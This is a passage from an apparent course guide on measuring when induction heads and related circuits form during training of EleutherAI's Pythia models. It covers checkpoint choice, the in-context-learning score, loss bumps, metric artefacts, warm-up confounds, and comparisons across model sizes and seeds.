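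Seven of the 12 checkpoints lie between steps 128 and 4,000, where published measurements suggest induction heads form. The other five show the starting point and what happens later. The total is within the Bau Lab's limit of 8 to 15.

The clearest plot has three stacked panels that share a logarithmic axis of tokens processed. The top panel shows the induction score, with one line per head and one colour per layer. The middle panel does the same for the previous-token score, and the bottom panel shows the two losses. A dotted line at 0.014 marks evenly spread attention. Each checkpoint should have a visible dot, because the lines between dots are only interpolated.

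Averaging over heads would hide the result. The 70M model has 48 heads, so if one head's score rose from 0 to 1, the average would rise by only 0.02. For the 2.8B model, which has 1,024 heads, a grid of coloured cells for each checkpoint is easier to read than a line for each head.

Knowing which layers tend to contain induction heads makes them easier to find. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found them in the last layer. In five- and six-layer models that also had MLP layers (the parts of a transformer that process each position separately), they were mostly in the second-to-last layer. In models with 24 and 40 layers, most were in the first half of the layers.

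### The original measurements

The exercise is a small version of a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues, who analysed 34 models over the course of training, with one run per model. The small models had one to six layers and 200 checkpoints each, saved over about 10 billion tokens. The six larger ones ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters but had only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, which made the shape of their curves harder to judge.

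To measure how much a model gains from context in ordinary text, they used an in-context-learning score:

in-context-learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

The score is an average over 10,000 texts of 512 tokens, with the same texts used for every checkpoint and model. It is negative when later tokens are easier to predict. The paper subtracts in the opposite order at one point, so students should check the sign before comparing curves.

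This gain, the drop in loss from position 50 to position 500, grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.) At 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, taking the geometric mean. Prefix-matching scores rose abruptly in the same window, and the loss curve had a bump there. The one-layer models, which can't form induction heads, never gained much from context.

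In Pythia, 2.5 to 5 billion tokens would be about steps 1,190 to 2,380, and the only saved checkpoint in that range is step 2,000.

Students can calculate this score for Pythia too, but they need a lot of text. If the losses of individual tokens vary by about 3 nats, which is plausible, the difference between two positions has a standard error of about 0.4 nats with 100 texts, which is as large as the effect. With 10,000 texts, the error falls to 0.04. Students can use fewer texts if they average over ranges of positions, such as 40 to 60 and 490 to 510, instead of using single tokens.

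The score isn't a good way to rank models. After the change, Olsson and colleagues found almost the same value in a two-layer model and in one with 13 billion parameters. The larger model is better at every position, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, before the range the score covers. A model can also show a larger gain by becoming worse at token 50. The repeated string avoids both problems but tests only literal repetition. The in-context-learning score includes any benefit from earlier text, such as clues about topic and style.

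Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They rated their own evidence for this claim and for a weaker one:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
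| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The strong ratings depend mainly on removing heads from small models, which Olsson and colleagues did not do for the large ones. On its own, the finding that the heads and the ability appear together was rated medium and correlational in all six cases. The checkpoint exercise also produces correlational evidence. Olsson and colleagues considered their case stronger for the moment of the change than for the end of training, because a model could change a lot internally while its score stayed constant.

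### When the heads form in Pythia

In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Li (2026) made the same kind of measurements on 22 public checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. Up to 0.5 billion tokens, head scores were about 0.01, roughly what evenly spread attention gives. The heads formed between 1 and 4 billion tokens. The previous-token score rose first, from 0.37 at step 512 in both models to 0.95 at step 1,000. Induction scores and the drop in loss on the second copy followed within the same window.

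The 160M model is a good choice for a class because students can check their own previous-token curves against these numbers. Small differences in the test strings will shift the values slightly, but a curve that is still flat at step 1,000 probably means there is a mistake in the code.

Li's window and Olsson and colleagues' overlap between 2.5 and 4 billion tokens. The two projects used different models, training text and sets of checkpoints, so an exact match would be surprising, but both place the change within the first few billion tokens. Only two Pythia checkpoints, steps 512 and 1,000, fall inside Li's window, so the data can show that the change was fast but little about how it progressed.

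The previous-token head forming first makes sense if the induction head depends on it, and Li checked the connection in the finished 410M model. For each of three induction heads, Li ranked all the heads in earlier layers by how closely their output matched what the induction head's attention weights read. The same previous-token head, in layer 5, ranked first for all three, out of 128 to 176 candidates.

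Theory predicts a different order. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* reduces a two-layer transformer to three adjustable numbers, which control attention to the previous token, matching the current token with an earlier copy, and outputting what the second layer finds. The paper proves that the output number grows first, the matching number second, and the previous-token number last. In that model, attending to the previous token does little to lower the loss until the other two numbers have grown.

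The mismatch is probably due to the training task. The toy model learns only to look up labels in a list, where previous-token attention is of little use by itself. In ordinary text it helps straight away, because two preceding words predict the next one better than a single word does. Learning it would therefore lower Pythia's loss even before any induction head exists. This explanation is plausible but untested. The same paper proves that the time until the induction head forms grows with the square of the number of item-label pairs in the context. Students can't check that on Pythia, because all its models were trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens.

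Before downloading any checkpoints, Li also wrote down the question of whether the weights could be used to predict which head would become the previous-token head, and later found that they could not. Pythia encodes position by rotating some of the numbers that attention compares, and Li measured how much of each head's rotated part can be used to distinguish "before" from "after". At step 512, when the behaviour was already forming, the eventual previous-token head ranked only at the 3rd or 4th percentile on this measure within its model. By step 1,000, it ranked between the 90th and 99th percentile.

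This doesn't settle Nanda's open problem of whether the initial weights determine which heads form the circuit, because Li tested one family of measures on one run of each of two models, and a different measure might work. The lesson for a class is that the attention pattern gave an earlier sign than the weight measure. The previous-token score was already 0.37 at step 512, when the weight measure still pointed the wrong way.

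### Three models with a billion parameters

Xu examined ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B and two AI2 models, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu tested the models on 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, in which a random pair A B appears once and A appears again at the end. Xu divided each head's attention to B by a baseline for other positions and counted a head as an induction head if the ratio was at least 50. In a sequence of this length, a ratio of 50 requires at most about a fifth of the head's attention to be on B.

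By this test, induction heads were present at about 6 billion tokens in Pythia, 10 billion in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE. These figures are upper limits on when the heads formed. OLMoE's first public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, so its heads may have formed much earlier. Xu's main set of Pythia checkpoints skips from step 512 to step 3,000. Between those two checkpoints, the final model's strongest induction head, head 4 in layer 4, went from 3.9 times the baseline to 171.8 times.

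In Xu's own control experiment, the strongest head in Pythia 1B had already reached 125 times the baseline at step 1,000. At least one head had therefore passed the threshold by 2.1 billion tokens, which fits Li's window much better than the 6 billion figure does.

Unlike Li, Xu reports an early signal, the participation ratio, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a head's output varies across the test sequences. For head 4 in layer 4, the ratio rose from 2.6 at 0.13 billion tokens to 27 at 0.54 billion, while the head's attention to B was still below the baseline. For all ten final induction heads Xu examined across the three models, the ratio was elevated at or before the checkpoint where the head passed the threshold.

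Xu describes the lead in Pythia as about twelvefold, from 0.54 to 6.3 billion tokens, but because of the missing checkpoints it could be anything from about twofold to twelvefold. The signal also can't be used to identify future induction heads. Xu chose the heads from the finished model and looked backwards, and points out that other kinds of head have high ratios too. The result is compatible with Li's negative one, since a head's output can become more varied early on without indicating what the head will end up doing.

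The set of induction heads changed during training, which is the most important finding for the exercise. When Xu screened every head separately at each checkpoint, the heads that passed at the first checkpoint with any induction heads were often not the ones that passed at the end. Heads that passed at both checkpoints made up 33% of those that passed at either one in Pythia and OLMo, and 29% in OLMoE. In Pythia, head 7 in layer 5 started at 164 times the baseline, nearly as strong as head 4 in layer 4, but fell to about the threshold by the end. Head 0 in layer 7 did not pass at first but finished at 113 times the baseline. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads dropped from over 150 to 3 or less. OLMo gained heads and lost none.

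Each final set has only three or four heads, so a single head near the threshold can change the overlap a lot. Xu got overlaps between 0.2 and 0.5 with thresholds from 30 to 100. Still, the choice of threshold can't explain a fall from over 150 to 3 or less.

Students should therefore score every head at every checkpoint, as the code above does. Plotting the history of only the final model's induction heads gives a much tidier figure, but in Pythia 1B it could leave out head 7 in layer 5, one of the two strongest induction heads at 6 billion tokens.

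## Loss bumps and phase changes

Students can score heads only at steps where EleutherAI saved the weights. The training loss is available at many more steps because the training program logged it during the run. In the models that Olsson and colleagues trained, the formation of induction heads showed up in the loss as a bump, a short stretch where the curve departs from its smooth decline.

A loss curve normally falls steeply at first and then more and more gradually. In a made-up example, the loss might drop by 0.10, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.05 nats over four successive 100-step intervals. If the drops were 0.10, 0.05, 0.09 and 0.06 instead, the curve would have a bump because the decline slowed and then sped up, even though the loss never rose.

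Olsson and colleagues found only one bump in the loss curve during training, and it coincided with the rise in prefix-matching scores between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. One-layer models had no bump, and the loss curves of the deeper small models first diverged from those of the one-layer models at this point. The loss is an average over many thousands of tokens, and an ability such as arithmetic affects so few of them that learning it would hardly change the curve. A visible bump therefore means that predictions changed across a lot of ordinary text.

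### Following the losses on individual tokens

The average loss doesn't show which predictions changed. To find out, Olsson and colleagues compared checkpoints token by token:

1. They took 10,000 texts and picked one token at random from each, keeping the same tokens for every checkpoint and model.
2. At each checkpoint they recorded the log-probability that the model gave to each of these tokens. That turns a checkpoint into a list of 10,000 numbers, or a point in a space with 10,000 dimensions.
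3. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the points differ most, and then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining difference. Plotting each checkpoint by its position along these two directions gives a path through training.

The paths turned during the same window as the bump. Those of the one-layer models did not.

For Pythia, students can store the losses in a table with one row per checkpoint and one column per token. The analysis then takes three lines:

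```python
X = losses - losses.mean(dim=0)
U, S, Vh = torch.linalg.svd(X, full_matrices=False)
path = U[:, :2] * S[:2]          # two coordinates for each checkpoint
```

It's best to leave out step 0 and the first few checkpoints, because the large early drop in loss would dominate both directions.

A turn in the path means that the model has started to improve on different tokens, whether quickly or slowly. For example, the path would turn if a model steadily got better at common word pairs and then steadily got better at repeated names.

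Pythia has no one-layer model to serve as a control, so students should check which tokens became easier or harder to predict. Olsson and colleagues did this with the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. The phrase " The Dursleys" occurs several times, and the family name is split into several tokens. The last of these became much easier to predict during the phase change. In the first " Mrs Potter", " Potter" became harder to predict because " Dursley" had followed " Mrs" both times before. An induction head would make this mistake. General improvement in the model would explain the better predictions but not the mistake, so the mistake is stronger evidence of induction heads.

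### Looking for a bump in Pythia's logs

Biderman and colleagues' published training configuration sets the logging interval to 10 steps, so a full run should have about 14,300 loss readings but only 154 checkpoints. Nearly 50 of the readings fall between the consecutive checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000, and about 100 fall between that one and the next, at step 2,000. A bump could start and finish within either gap, leaving no weights from inside it to examine.

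EleutherAI keeps the training logs on Weights & Biases, a website for recording training runs, and Ecosyste.ms's copy of the project page links to them. EleutherAI calls the collection messy, and its list of which log belongs to which model is incomplete. The list includes the 160M model but not the 70M one. Logs for the extra seeds are in a separate collection. Students should check a run's length before using it. In the first version of the suite, the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models were trained with batches twice as large, so a log that ends at step 71,500 belongs to a model that EleutherAI later replaced.

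To look for bumps, students plot the loss for the first 5,000 steps on a linear axis, average every five readings to reduce noise, and calculate how much the loss falls in each 50-step stretch. A bump is a run of stretches where the drops shrink and then grow again.

Noise shouldn't be a serious obstacle. If the average loss of a 2,048-token sequence varies by about 0.5 nats, which is plausible, then the average over a batch of 1,024 sequences has a standard error of about 0.016 nats. That is small compared with the growth in the gain from context, which was at least 0.25 nats in Olsson and colleagues' models. A single unusual batch can still cause a blip. The main Pythia models share one data order, so a blip at the same step in several sizes may come from the text. If so, a run with a different data order would not repeat it.

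Students may not find a bump. Li and Xu dated Pythia's induction heads from attention scores, not training loss, and Olsson and colleagues found their bump in other models with a different training schedule. It is not yet known whether Pythia's logs have a bump near the induction window. A smooth curve would also be a good result to hand in. It might mean that several heads formed at slightly different times, or that the steep early decline in loss hid their effect. It would not mean that Pythia lacks induction heads, since the attention scores show that it has them.

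### How gradual growth can look sudden

A logarithmic step axis can make steady growth look sudden. Suppose a score rises by 0.1 every thousand steps until it reaches 1 at step 10,000. On a logarithmic axis, the nine doublings from step 1 to step 512 take up two thirds of the plot, but the score gains only 0.05 over that stretch. It gains the other 0.95 in the last third, so the curve looks flat and then rises sharply.

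A logarithmic axis can also put a false bend in a loss curve. For example, a loss of 3 + 8·e^(−t/500) at step *t* is steepest at the start and flattens steadily on a linear axis. On a logarithmic axis, the same curve starts out level, drops fastest around step 500 and levels off again. This is why people looking for a bump need a linear axis. But on a linear axis covering all 143,000 steps, a change that takes 3,000 steps fills only 2 percent of the width and looks abrupt. A linear axis covering only the first few thousand steps avoids both problems.

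**The metric**

In the invented example below, the probability of the correct token rises by the same amount at every checkpoint. The model has only one other plausible answer, and all the test questions are equally hard.

| Probability of the correct token | Loss (nats) | Accuracy, counting the likeliest token | Chance of ten correct tokens in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1.05 | 0% | 0.003% |
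| 0.45 | 0.80 | 0% | 0.03% |
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 100% | 0.3% |
| 0.65 | 0.43 | 100% | 1.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.29 | 100% | 5.6% |
| 0.85 | 0.16 | 100% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 100% | 60% |

The loss falls smoothly, but accuracy jumps from 0 to 100 percent when the correct token becomes more likely than its rival. The chance of a correct ten-token answer stays near zero for most of the table, then rises sharply. Students would date the same improvement to different checkpoints depending on which of those last two columns they used.

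Loading only a few widely spaced checkpoints can make a gradual change look sudden, or hide a brief one. Suppose a score stays at 0.1 until step 10,000, climbs steadily to 0.9 by step 90,000 and then stays there. A student who loads only steps 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 will see 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same spacing for its main plots of Pythia's loss, with checkpoints at steps 0, 16, 128, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. That was enough for splitting the loss into components, the paper's purpose, but a bump around step 1,500 would not show up.

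Xu's data on heads that attend mostly to the first token show how much the axis and checkpoint spacing matter. Xu describes the growth in the number of these heads as gradual in Pythia 1B and as a sharp transition in OLMo 1B, where their share jumped from 7 to 70 percent between neighbouring checkpoints. Those checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, nearly half the length of a Pythia run. If growth was steady between them, it was about 0.4 percentage points per billion tokens. In Pythia, the share rose from 11 percent at step 3,000 to 30 percent at step 10,000, which is about 1.3 points per billion tokens, or three times as fast. OLMo's growth looks sharper because it came later in training, where a logarithmic axis squeezes more tokens into the same width.

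### Are sudden abilities an artefact of the metric?

The last two columns of the table illustrate a dispute that began with comparisons between model sizes. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described abilities that appear abruptly as models get larger. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the choice of metric can create such jumps, because a metric that counts each answer as entirely right or wrong can make smooth improvement look like a sudden jump. The argument applies equally to checkpoints of a single model.

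One reply is that the strict metric is sometimes the one that matters. A ten-digit code with one wrong digit doesn't open the door, so for someone who needs the code, the ability does arrive late and fast. This is a fair point about usefulness, but we can't tell from it whether anything sudden happened inside the model.

The answer to that question depends on whether the jump remains under a continuous metric. In Olsson and colleagues' models it did, since attention scores and loss are both continuous and both changed abruptly. The artefact argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a jump in the pun exercise's accuracy curve, but it doesn't explain the induction bump.

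He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia's readout in *Learning to Read Out* and found another way a continuous metric can mislead. The readout is the learned table that turns a model's last internal vector into token scores. When the metric rises, the vector may contain more information, or the readout may only have become better at using it. In Pythia, the readout reorganises most between steps 512 and about 1,600, which overlaps with the window for induction heads.

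The gap can be large early in training. In the 6.9B model at step 512, a probe could identify almost perfectly from the last internal vector whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. Yet the same model did no better than chance at choosing between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys to the cabinet". He and colleagues also combined the 1B model's vectors from step 256 with its readout from step 1,000, which lowered the loss by 1.5 nats.

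The induction exercise is partly protected from this problem because attention scores are computed without the readout, though the loss on the second copy still depends on it. If a head's induction score rises at one checkpoint and the loss falls only at a later one, an immature readout is one possible reason.

### A test for a phase change

Calling something a "phase change" should require more than a steep-looking plot. Biderman and colleagues, for example, also use the term for a change after step 65,000 in how accuracy depends on term frequency. A reasonable test would require the change to be fast per token compared with the training before and after it, to appear in several different measurements at the same time, and to happen again in other runs.

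Li's figures for the previous-token head in Pythia-160M show how to apply the speed criterion. The score was about 0.01 at step 256, 0.37 at step 512 and 0.95 at step 1,000, so it rose by about 0.67 per billion tokens in the first interval and 0.57 in the second. It had barely moved before step 256, and after step 1,000 it could rise by at most another 0.05 over the remaining training of nearly 298 billion tokens. The change was clearly fast across both intervals. The comparison with earlier training is more informative than the one with later training, because a score with a maximum of 1 has to level off eventually.

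*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tracks induction heads and function-vector heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction scores rose sharply at around step 1,000 and then levelled off or fell slightly. Function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, appeared at around step 16,000 and kept strengthening until the end. Only the induction heads look like a phase change, and the analysis used too few checkpoints (eight per model) to show precisely how fast they formed. Accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt began to improve when the induction heads appeared, but it continued to improve throughout training, even after induction scores had stopped rising.

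When students check whether several measurements agree, they should choose ones that could have disagreed. Two versions of the induction score don't count as separate evidence. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) defines its transition by both induction heads and syntactic attention structure, which means attention patterns that follow the grammatical links between words, such as a verb and its subject. This is a better choice because a model could develop either one without the other.

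Olsson and colleagues' evidence that the phase change recurs across runs is weaker than the number of models suggests. They trained each model once, and models with the same dataset saw the same examples in the same order, so something in the text could have set the timing for all of them. That is less likely because the phase change developed in the same way in another set of small models, which they trained on books alone. Pythia's extra seeds allow a more direct check.

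### The warm-up confound

Even ten seeds can't rule out warm-up as an explanation. Warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate climbs from near zero to its maximum. According to He and colleagues, Pythia's warm-up ends at step 1,430, which is exactly 1 percent of the run and about 3.0 billion tokens. The rate then declines slowly to a tenth of its maximum. All the seeds follow this schedule, so an effect of warm-up would appear at the same step in each.

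Warm-up ends at step 1,430, inside Li's window for induction heads (1 to 4 billion tokens). Pythia's evenly spaced checkpoints begin at step 1,000, during warm-up, and the next is at step 2,000, after warm-up has ended. A student who compares these two checkpoints is comparing two stages of the learning-rate schedule as well as two stages of the circuit.

The *end* of warm-up can't have started the process, because by step 1,000 the previous-token head in Pythia-160M had already reached 0.95 and the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B was well past Xu's threshold. But the rising learning rate may have affected how fast the heads formed. If the rate rises in a straight line, the first 512 steps are equivalent to about 92 steps at the full rate, and the next 488 to 258. The weights can move nearly three times as far in the second stretch, so a change that depends on total movement would seem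 to speed up without any other cause.

Olsson and colleagues considered this explanation for their own models, but their paper is not quite consistent about it. In the main text, they write that the phase change doesn't appear to match any scheduled change, including warm-up. In the technical details, they list warm-up, which took up the first 1.5 billion tokens, as falling within the range of the phase change. Pythia's warm-up lasts twice as long in tokens, yet its induction heads formed no later than theirs. This is only weak evidence against warm-up determining when the heads form, because the two sets of models differ in many other ways.

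An experiment with a modified architecture is more convincing. Olsson and colleagues let each attention head mix information from the previous token into its key vectors, which removes the need for a separate previous-token head. One-layer models then learned to use context much better, and two-layer models did so earlier than ordinary two-layer models. The modified models had the same training schedule as the ordinary small models, so the schedule alone can't determine when the change happens, though it could still affect the timing.

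To measure that shift, students or their teachers would have to train the same model several times with different warm-up lengths, keeping the initial weights and the data order fixed. Suppose the induction score passes some threshold at step 1,000 in the standard run. The possible explanations then predict different dates:

| If the timing depends on ... | Warm-up of 715 steps | 1,430 steps | 2,860 steps |
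|---|---|---|---|
| the number of tokens processed | step 1,000 | step 1,000 | step 1,000 |
| the sum of all learning rates so far | step 707 | step 1,000 | step 1,414 |
| the learning rate reaching a certain level | step 500 | step 1,000 | step 2,000 |

He and colleagues ran the closest experiment to this one. They trained a 31M model on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data, once with the usual warm-up and once with half of it. Halving the warm-up didn't change when the readout developed. However, they trained only one model per condition and did not measure induction heads, and their checkpoints may have been too far apart to show a shift. The measure they tracked peaked at step 64 in the standard run. If the sum of learning rates set the timing, halving the warm-up would move that peak to about step 45, which lies between the checkpoints at 32 and 64.

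A well-equipped class could run the proper experiment. Biderman and colleagues report that a full run of the 70M model took 510 GPU-hours on A100s, so 3,000 steps should take about 11 GPU-hours at the same efficiency, and three runs about 32. Saving weights every 50 steps would be enough to separate the dates in the table. teys7007 has already released a retrained model, *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, with checkpoints at that interval through part of early training.

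## Comparing model sizes and random seeds

A student who sees induction heads form by step 1,000 in Pythia-160M has measured one run of one model. With another size or seed, they might form at a different step, or a different set of heads might become induction heads. Pythia lets students check both size and seed, but models of different sizes also differ in other ways, and most of the extra seeds change two things at once, so students need to choose carefully which runs to compare.

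### Circuits in five sizes

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for circuits at all 154 checkpoints of five Pythia models, from 70M to 2.8B. They also tested the 6.9B and 12B models on the same tasks, but finding circuits in those would have cost too much. They used four tasks:

| Task | Example | Right answer | Examples used |
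|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary", not "John" | 70 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he", not "she" | 70 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | any number from 33 to 99 | 200 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are", not "is" | 200 |

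For each task, they measured how strongly a model prefers right answers to wrong ones. They then found the circuit in three steps:

1. They paired each prompt with a corrupted version that favours a wrong answer. In the first example, the corrupted prompt has Mary giving the drink.
2. They estimated how much performance would change if a given connection between two components carried its signal from the corrupted prompt instead. The estimate uses gradients, so the number of passes through the model doesn't grow with the number of connections. Testing connections one at a time is more accurate but too slow for this many checkpoints.
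3. They ranked the connections by this estimate and searched for the smallest set that keeps at least 80 percent of the model's performance when all the other connections carry corrupted signals. The search stopped at 5 percent of the connections.

They then scored the attention heads in each circuit for four known roles:

| Kind of head | What it does | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Continues a repeated sequence | Soon after 2 billion tokens in most models |
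| Successor | Finds an item such as "Thursday" and raises the next one, "Friday" | About the same time |
| Name-mover | Attends to the correct name and copies it | 2 to 8 billion tokens |
| Copy-suppression | Lowers the score of an earlier word that the model is about to repeat | Same range, at varying speeds |

The models learned the greater-than task right after the induction heads appeared, and learned indirect object identification when the name-mover heads appeared or just after. The timing is similar in models from 70M to 2.8B parameters. It is only known coarsely, because 2 to 8 billion tokens corresponds to about steps 950 to 3,800, and Pythia has only three checkpoints in that range.

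A head counted towards these curves only if it was in the task's circuit, and Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits found before a model can do the task generally mean little. An induction head that formed early but did not yet help with the greater-than task could therefore be missing from the curves. This may make heads and abilities seem to emerge closer together in training than they do. The students' version of the measurement avoids this problem because it scores every head on repeated random tokens.

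Beyond a certain size, larger models learned the tasks no faster. Models above 70M all learned the gendered pronoun task at roughly the same rate, as did models above 160M on the greater-than task. The 410M to 2.8B models learned indirect object identification fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models had learning curves more like the 160M model's. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn skills in order of how often those skills are needed to predict the training text, which would be the same order for every size because all sizes were trained on the same text.

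### Roles that pass from head to head

Heads other than induction heads can also lose their roles. In the 160M model, head 6 in layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, head 9 in layer 5, lost that behaviour near the end of training, just as head 0 in layer 11 gained it. Performance on the tasks stayed steady throughout.

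To find out whether the model's method had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the finished 160M model identifies the indirect object. In the example with John and Mary, it works like this:

1. Induction heads respond to the second "John", which signals that the name is a repeat.
2. S-inhibition heads pass this signal to the last position, where it steers the name-movers away from "John".
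3. The name-movers copy "Mary" to the output, while copy-suppression heads push "John" down.

They then measured how much each step matters at earlier checkpoints. They ablated the heads with a given role and divided the effect by the effect of ablating everything that could influence the same point in the circuit. A result of 100 percent would mean that those heads account for the whole effect. The results were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the last step, from the time the circuit formed until the end of training. This held for the 160M model, which they tested at every checkpoint, and for the three larger models, which they tested at about a third of the checkpoints. The 70M model never learned the task.

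This is good evidence that the method persists even when the heads carrying it out change. But the test covered only the method already found in the finished model. The scores were 50 to 70 percent, so a second method could have grown or shrunk alongside it. One difference between sizes was that the larger models' circuits included duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier copy of the current token, and the 160M model's did not.

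A circuit's components changed more during training than the method it used. Tigges and colleagues compared each circuit with those at earlier checkpoints by dividing the number of components the two circuits shared by the number that appeared in either. Larger models tended to have more stable circuits, but the gendered-pronoun circuits could change a lot even late in training. Circuit size also increased with model size, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task.

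A class can therefore compare heads across model sizes by role rather than by number, since head 6 in layer 4 of one model has no special relation to head 6 in layer 4 of another. These tasks were simple ones, chosen because small models can do them, and Tigges and colleagues expect that results might differ on harder tasks.

### A change that only the larger models show

In the original Pythia paper, Biderman and colleagues compared accuracy on arithmetic and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with how often the relevant terms occur in the training text. A model might, for instance, do better on sums with common numbers than on sums with rare ones. The link between accuracy and frequency was largely absent until around step 65,000, when it appeared mainly in models with 2.8 billion or more parameters.

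Step 65,000 is 45 percent of the way through the run, after about 136 billion tokens. By then, induction heads had been present for well over 100 billion tokens. A class that looked only at induction heads might conclude that model size hardly affects development, while one that looked only at term frequency would conclude that size has a large effect.

The two results are compatible. Accuracy can depend on term frequency only if the model gets some of the questions right. A small model that fails on common and rare numbers alike will show no link between accuracy and frequency, even if it has learned more about the common numbers. The threshold at 2.8B may therefore partly reflect how hard the questions are. Students could check this by plotting the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy.

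This is a demanding project for a class. A single 2.8B checkpoint takes up about 5.6 GB, and students would also have to count terms in the training text used up to each checkpoint. The 70M model is a useful control, since the link should not appear there.

### Is the shared timing due to shared settings?

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* also places the sharp rise of induction heads at around step 1,000 in seven Pythia models. But every Pythia model uses the same batch size, context length, warm-up period and data order, and any of these could determine this timing for all the sizes.

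*Predicting the Formation of Induction Heads* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) reports that a simple equation combining batch size and context length predicts when induction heads form. If that is right, we should expect Pythia models of different sizes to form them at about the same point, because they were all trained with the same batch size and context length. Models trained with other settings wouldn't necessarily form them at 2 billion tokens.

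The current suite can't separate tokens from steps, because each step always uses the same number of tokens. The first version of the suite can help, since its 160M, 410M and 1.4B models used batches twice as large. EleutherAI renamed those checkpoints to match the other sizes, so the one labelled `step1000` comes from training step 500. It can be compared with two checkpoints of the current 160M model, for which Li measured the previous-token score:

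| 160M checkpoint | Weight updates | Tokens | Previous-token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version, `step512` | 512 | 1.07 billion | 0.37 |
| Current version, `step1000` | 1,000 | 2.10 billion | 0.95 |
| First version, `step1000` | 500 | 2.10 billion | for students to measure |

A score near 0.95 would suggest that the number of tokens matters most, and a score near 0.37 that the number of updates does. A value in between could mean that both matter, or that timing depends on the sum of the learning rates. This is a single comparison, and between the versions EleutherAI also changed the software that computes attention. Still, it takes one extra download and tests something that comparing sizes cannot. Testing the effect of context length would need new training runs.

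### What changes along with size

EleutherAI kept a lot, but not everything, constant across the suite. The table combines EleutherAI's figures with the width of each head, which is the model's width (the length of its internal vectors) divided by the number of heads per layer.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Model width | Width of each head | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 6 | 4 | 128 | 32 | 0.001 |
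| 31M | 6 | 8 | 256 | 32 | 0.001 |
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 512 | 64 | 0.001 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 768 | 64 | 0.0006 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 64 | 0.0003 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 256 | 0.0003 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 128 | 0.0002 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 2,560 | 80 | 0.00016 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 128 | 0.00012 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 5,120 | 128 | 0.00012 |

The cleanest pair for a class is 31M and 70M. They have the same learning rate and the same number of layers and heads, so they differ in the table only in width. The best larger pair is 410M and 1.4B, which both have 24 layers of 16 heads each but have learning rates of 0.0003 and 0.0002. The 70M and 410M models differ in depth, number of heads and learning rate as well as width.

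The 1B model is awkward for comparisons because it has fewer layers than the 410M model and by far the widest heads in the suite. EleutherAI also trained it in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that covers a wider range of values with less precision than the float16 used for the other sizes. All of Xu's Pythia measurements come from the 1B model, so the small number of induction heads in it may not be typical of the suite.

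Pythia Paths traces the reported difference in the initial weights of the 6.9B and 12B models to a setting missing from their configuration files. EleutherAI's record only partly confirms this. Ecosyste.ms' *EleutherAI/pythia issues and pull requests* lists an open report titled "Inconsistent init methods of pythia-6.9b model", but a user wrote that title, and it doesn't mention the 12B model. The list of changes on EleutherAI's model cards doesn't mention the difference.

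Students can check this by loading the step 0 checkpoints of several model sizes and plotting the standard deviation of one type of weight matrix against model width. If the report is right, the 6.9B and 12B models should not follow the trend of the other models.

The 6.9B and 12B models learned indirect object identification more slowly than the mid-sized ones, but their size may not be the reason. They also have the lowest learning rate in the suite and possibly different starting weights.

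### Forty-five more runs

To study the effect of seeds, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine training runs at each of five model sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M). With the original runs, this gives ten seeds per size. Each of the 45 new runs has the usual 154 checkpoints, or about 7,000 in total.

The paper calls the original run seed 0, while EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1* card gives that run's seed as 1234. Both refer to the same model, which students should load as `pythia-160m` because there is no repository called `pythia-160m-seed0`.

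Each new seed changes the initial weights and the training data together. The training program shuffles the documents, joins them and cuts the result into sequences of equal length. A different shuffle puts different documents next to each other, so models with different seeds are trained on different sequences made from the same collection, rather than the same sequences in a different order.

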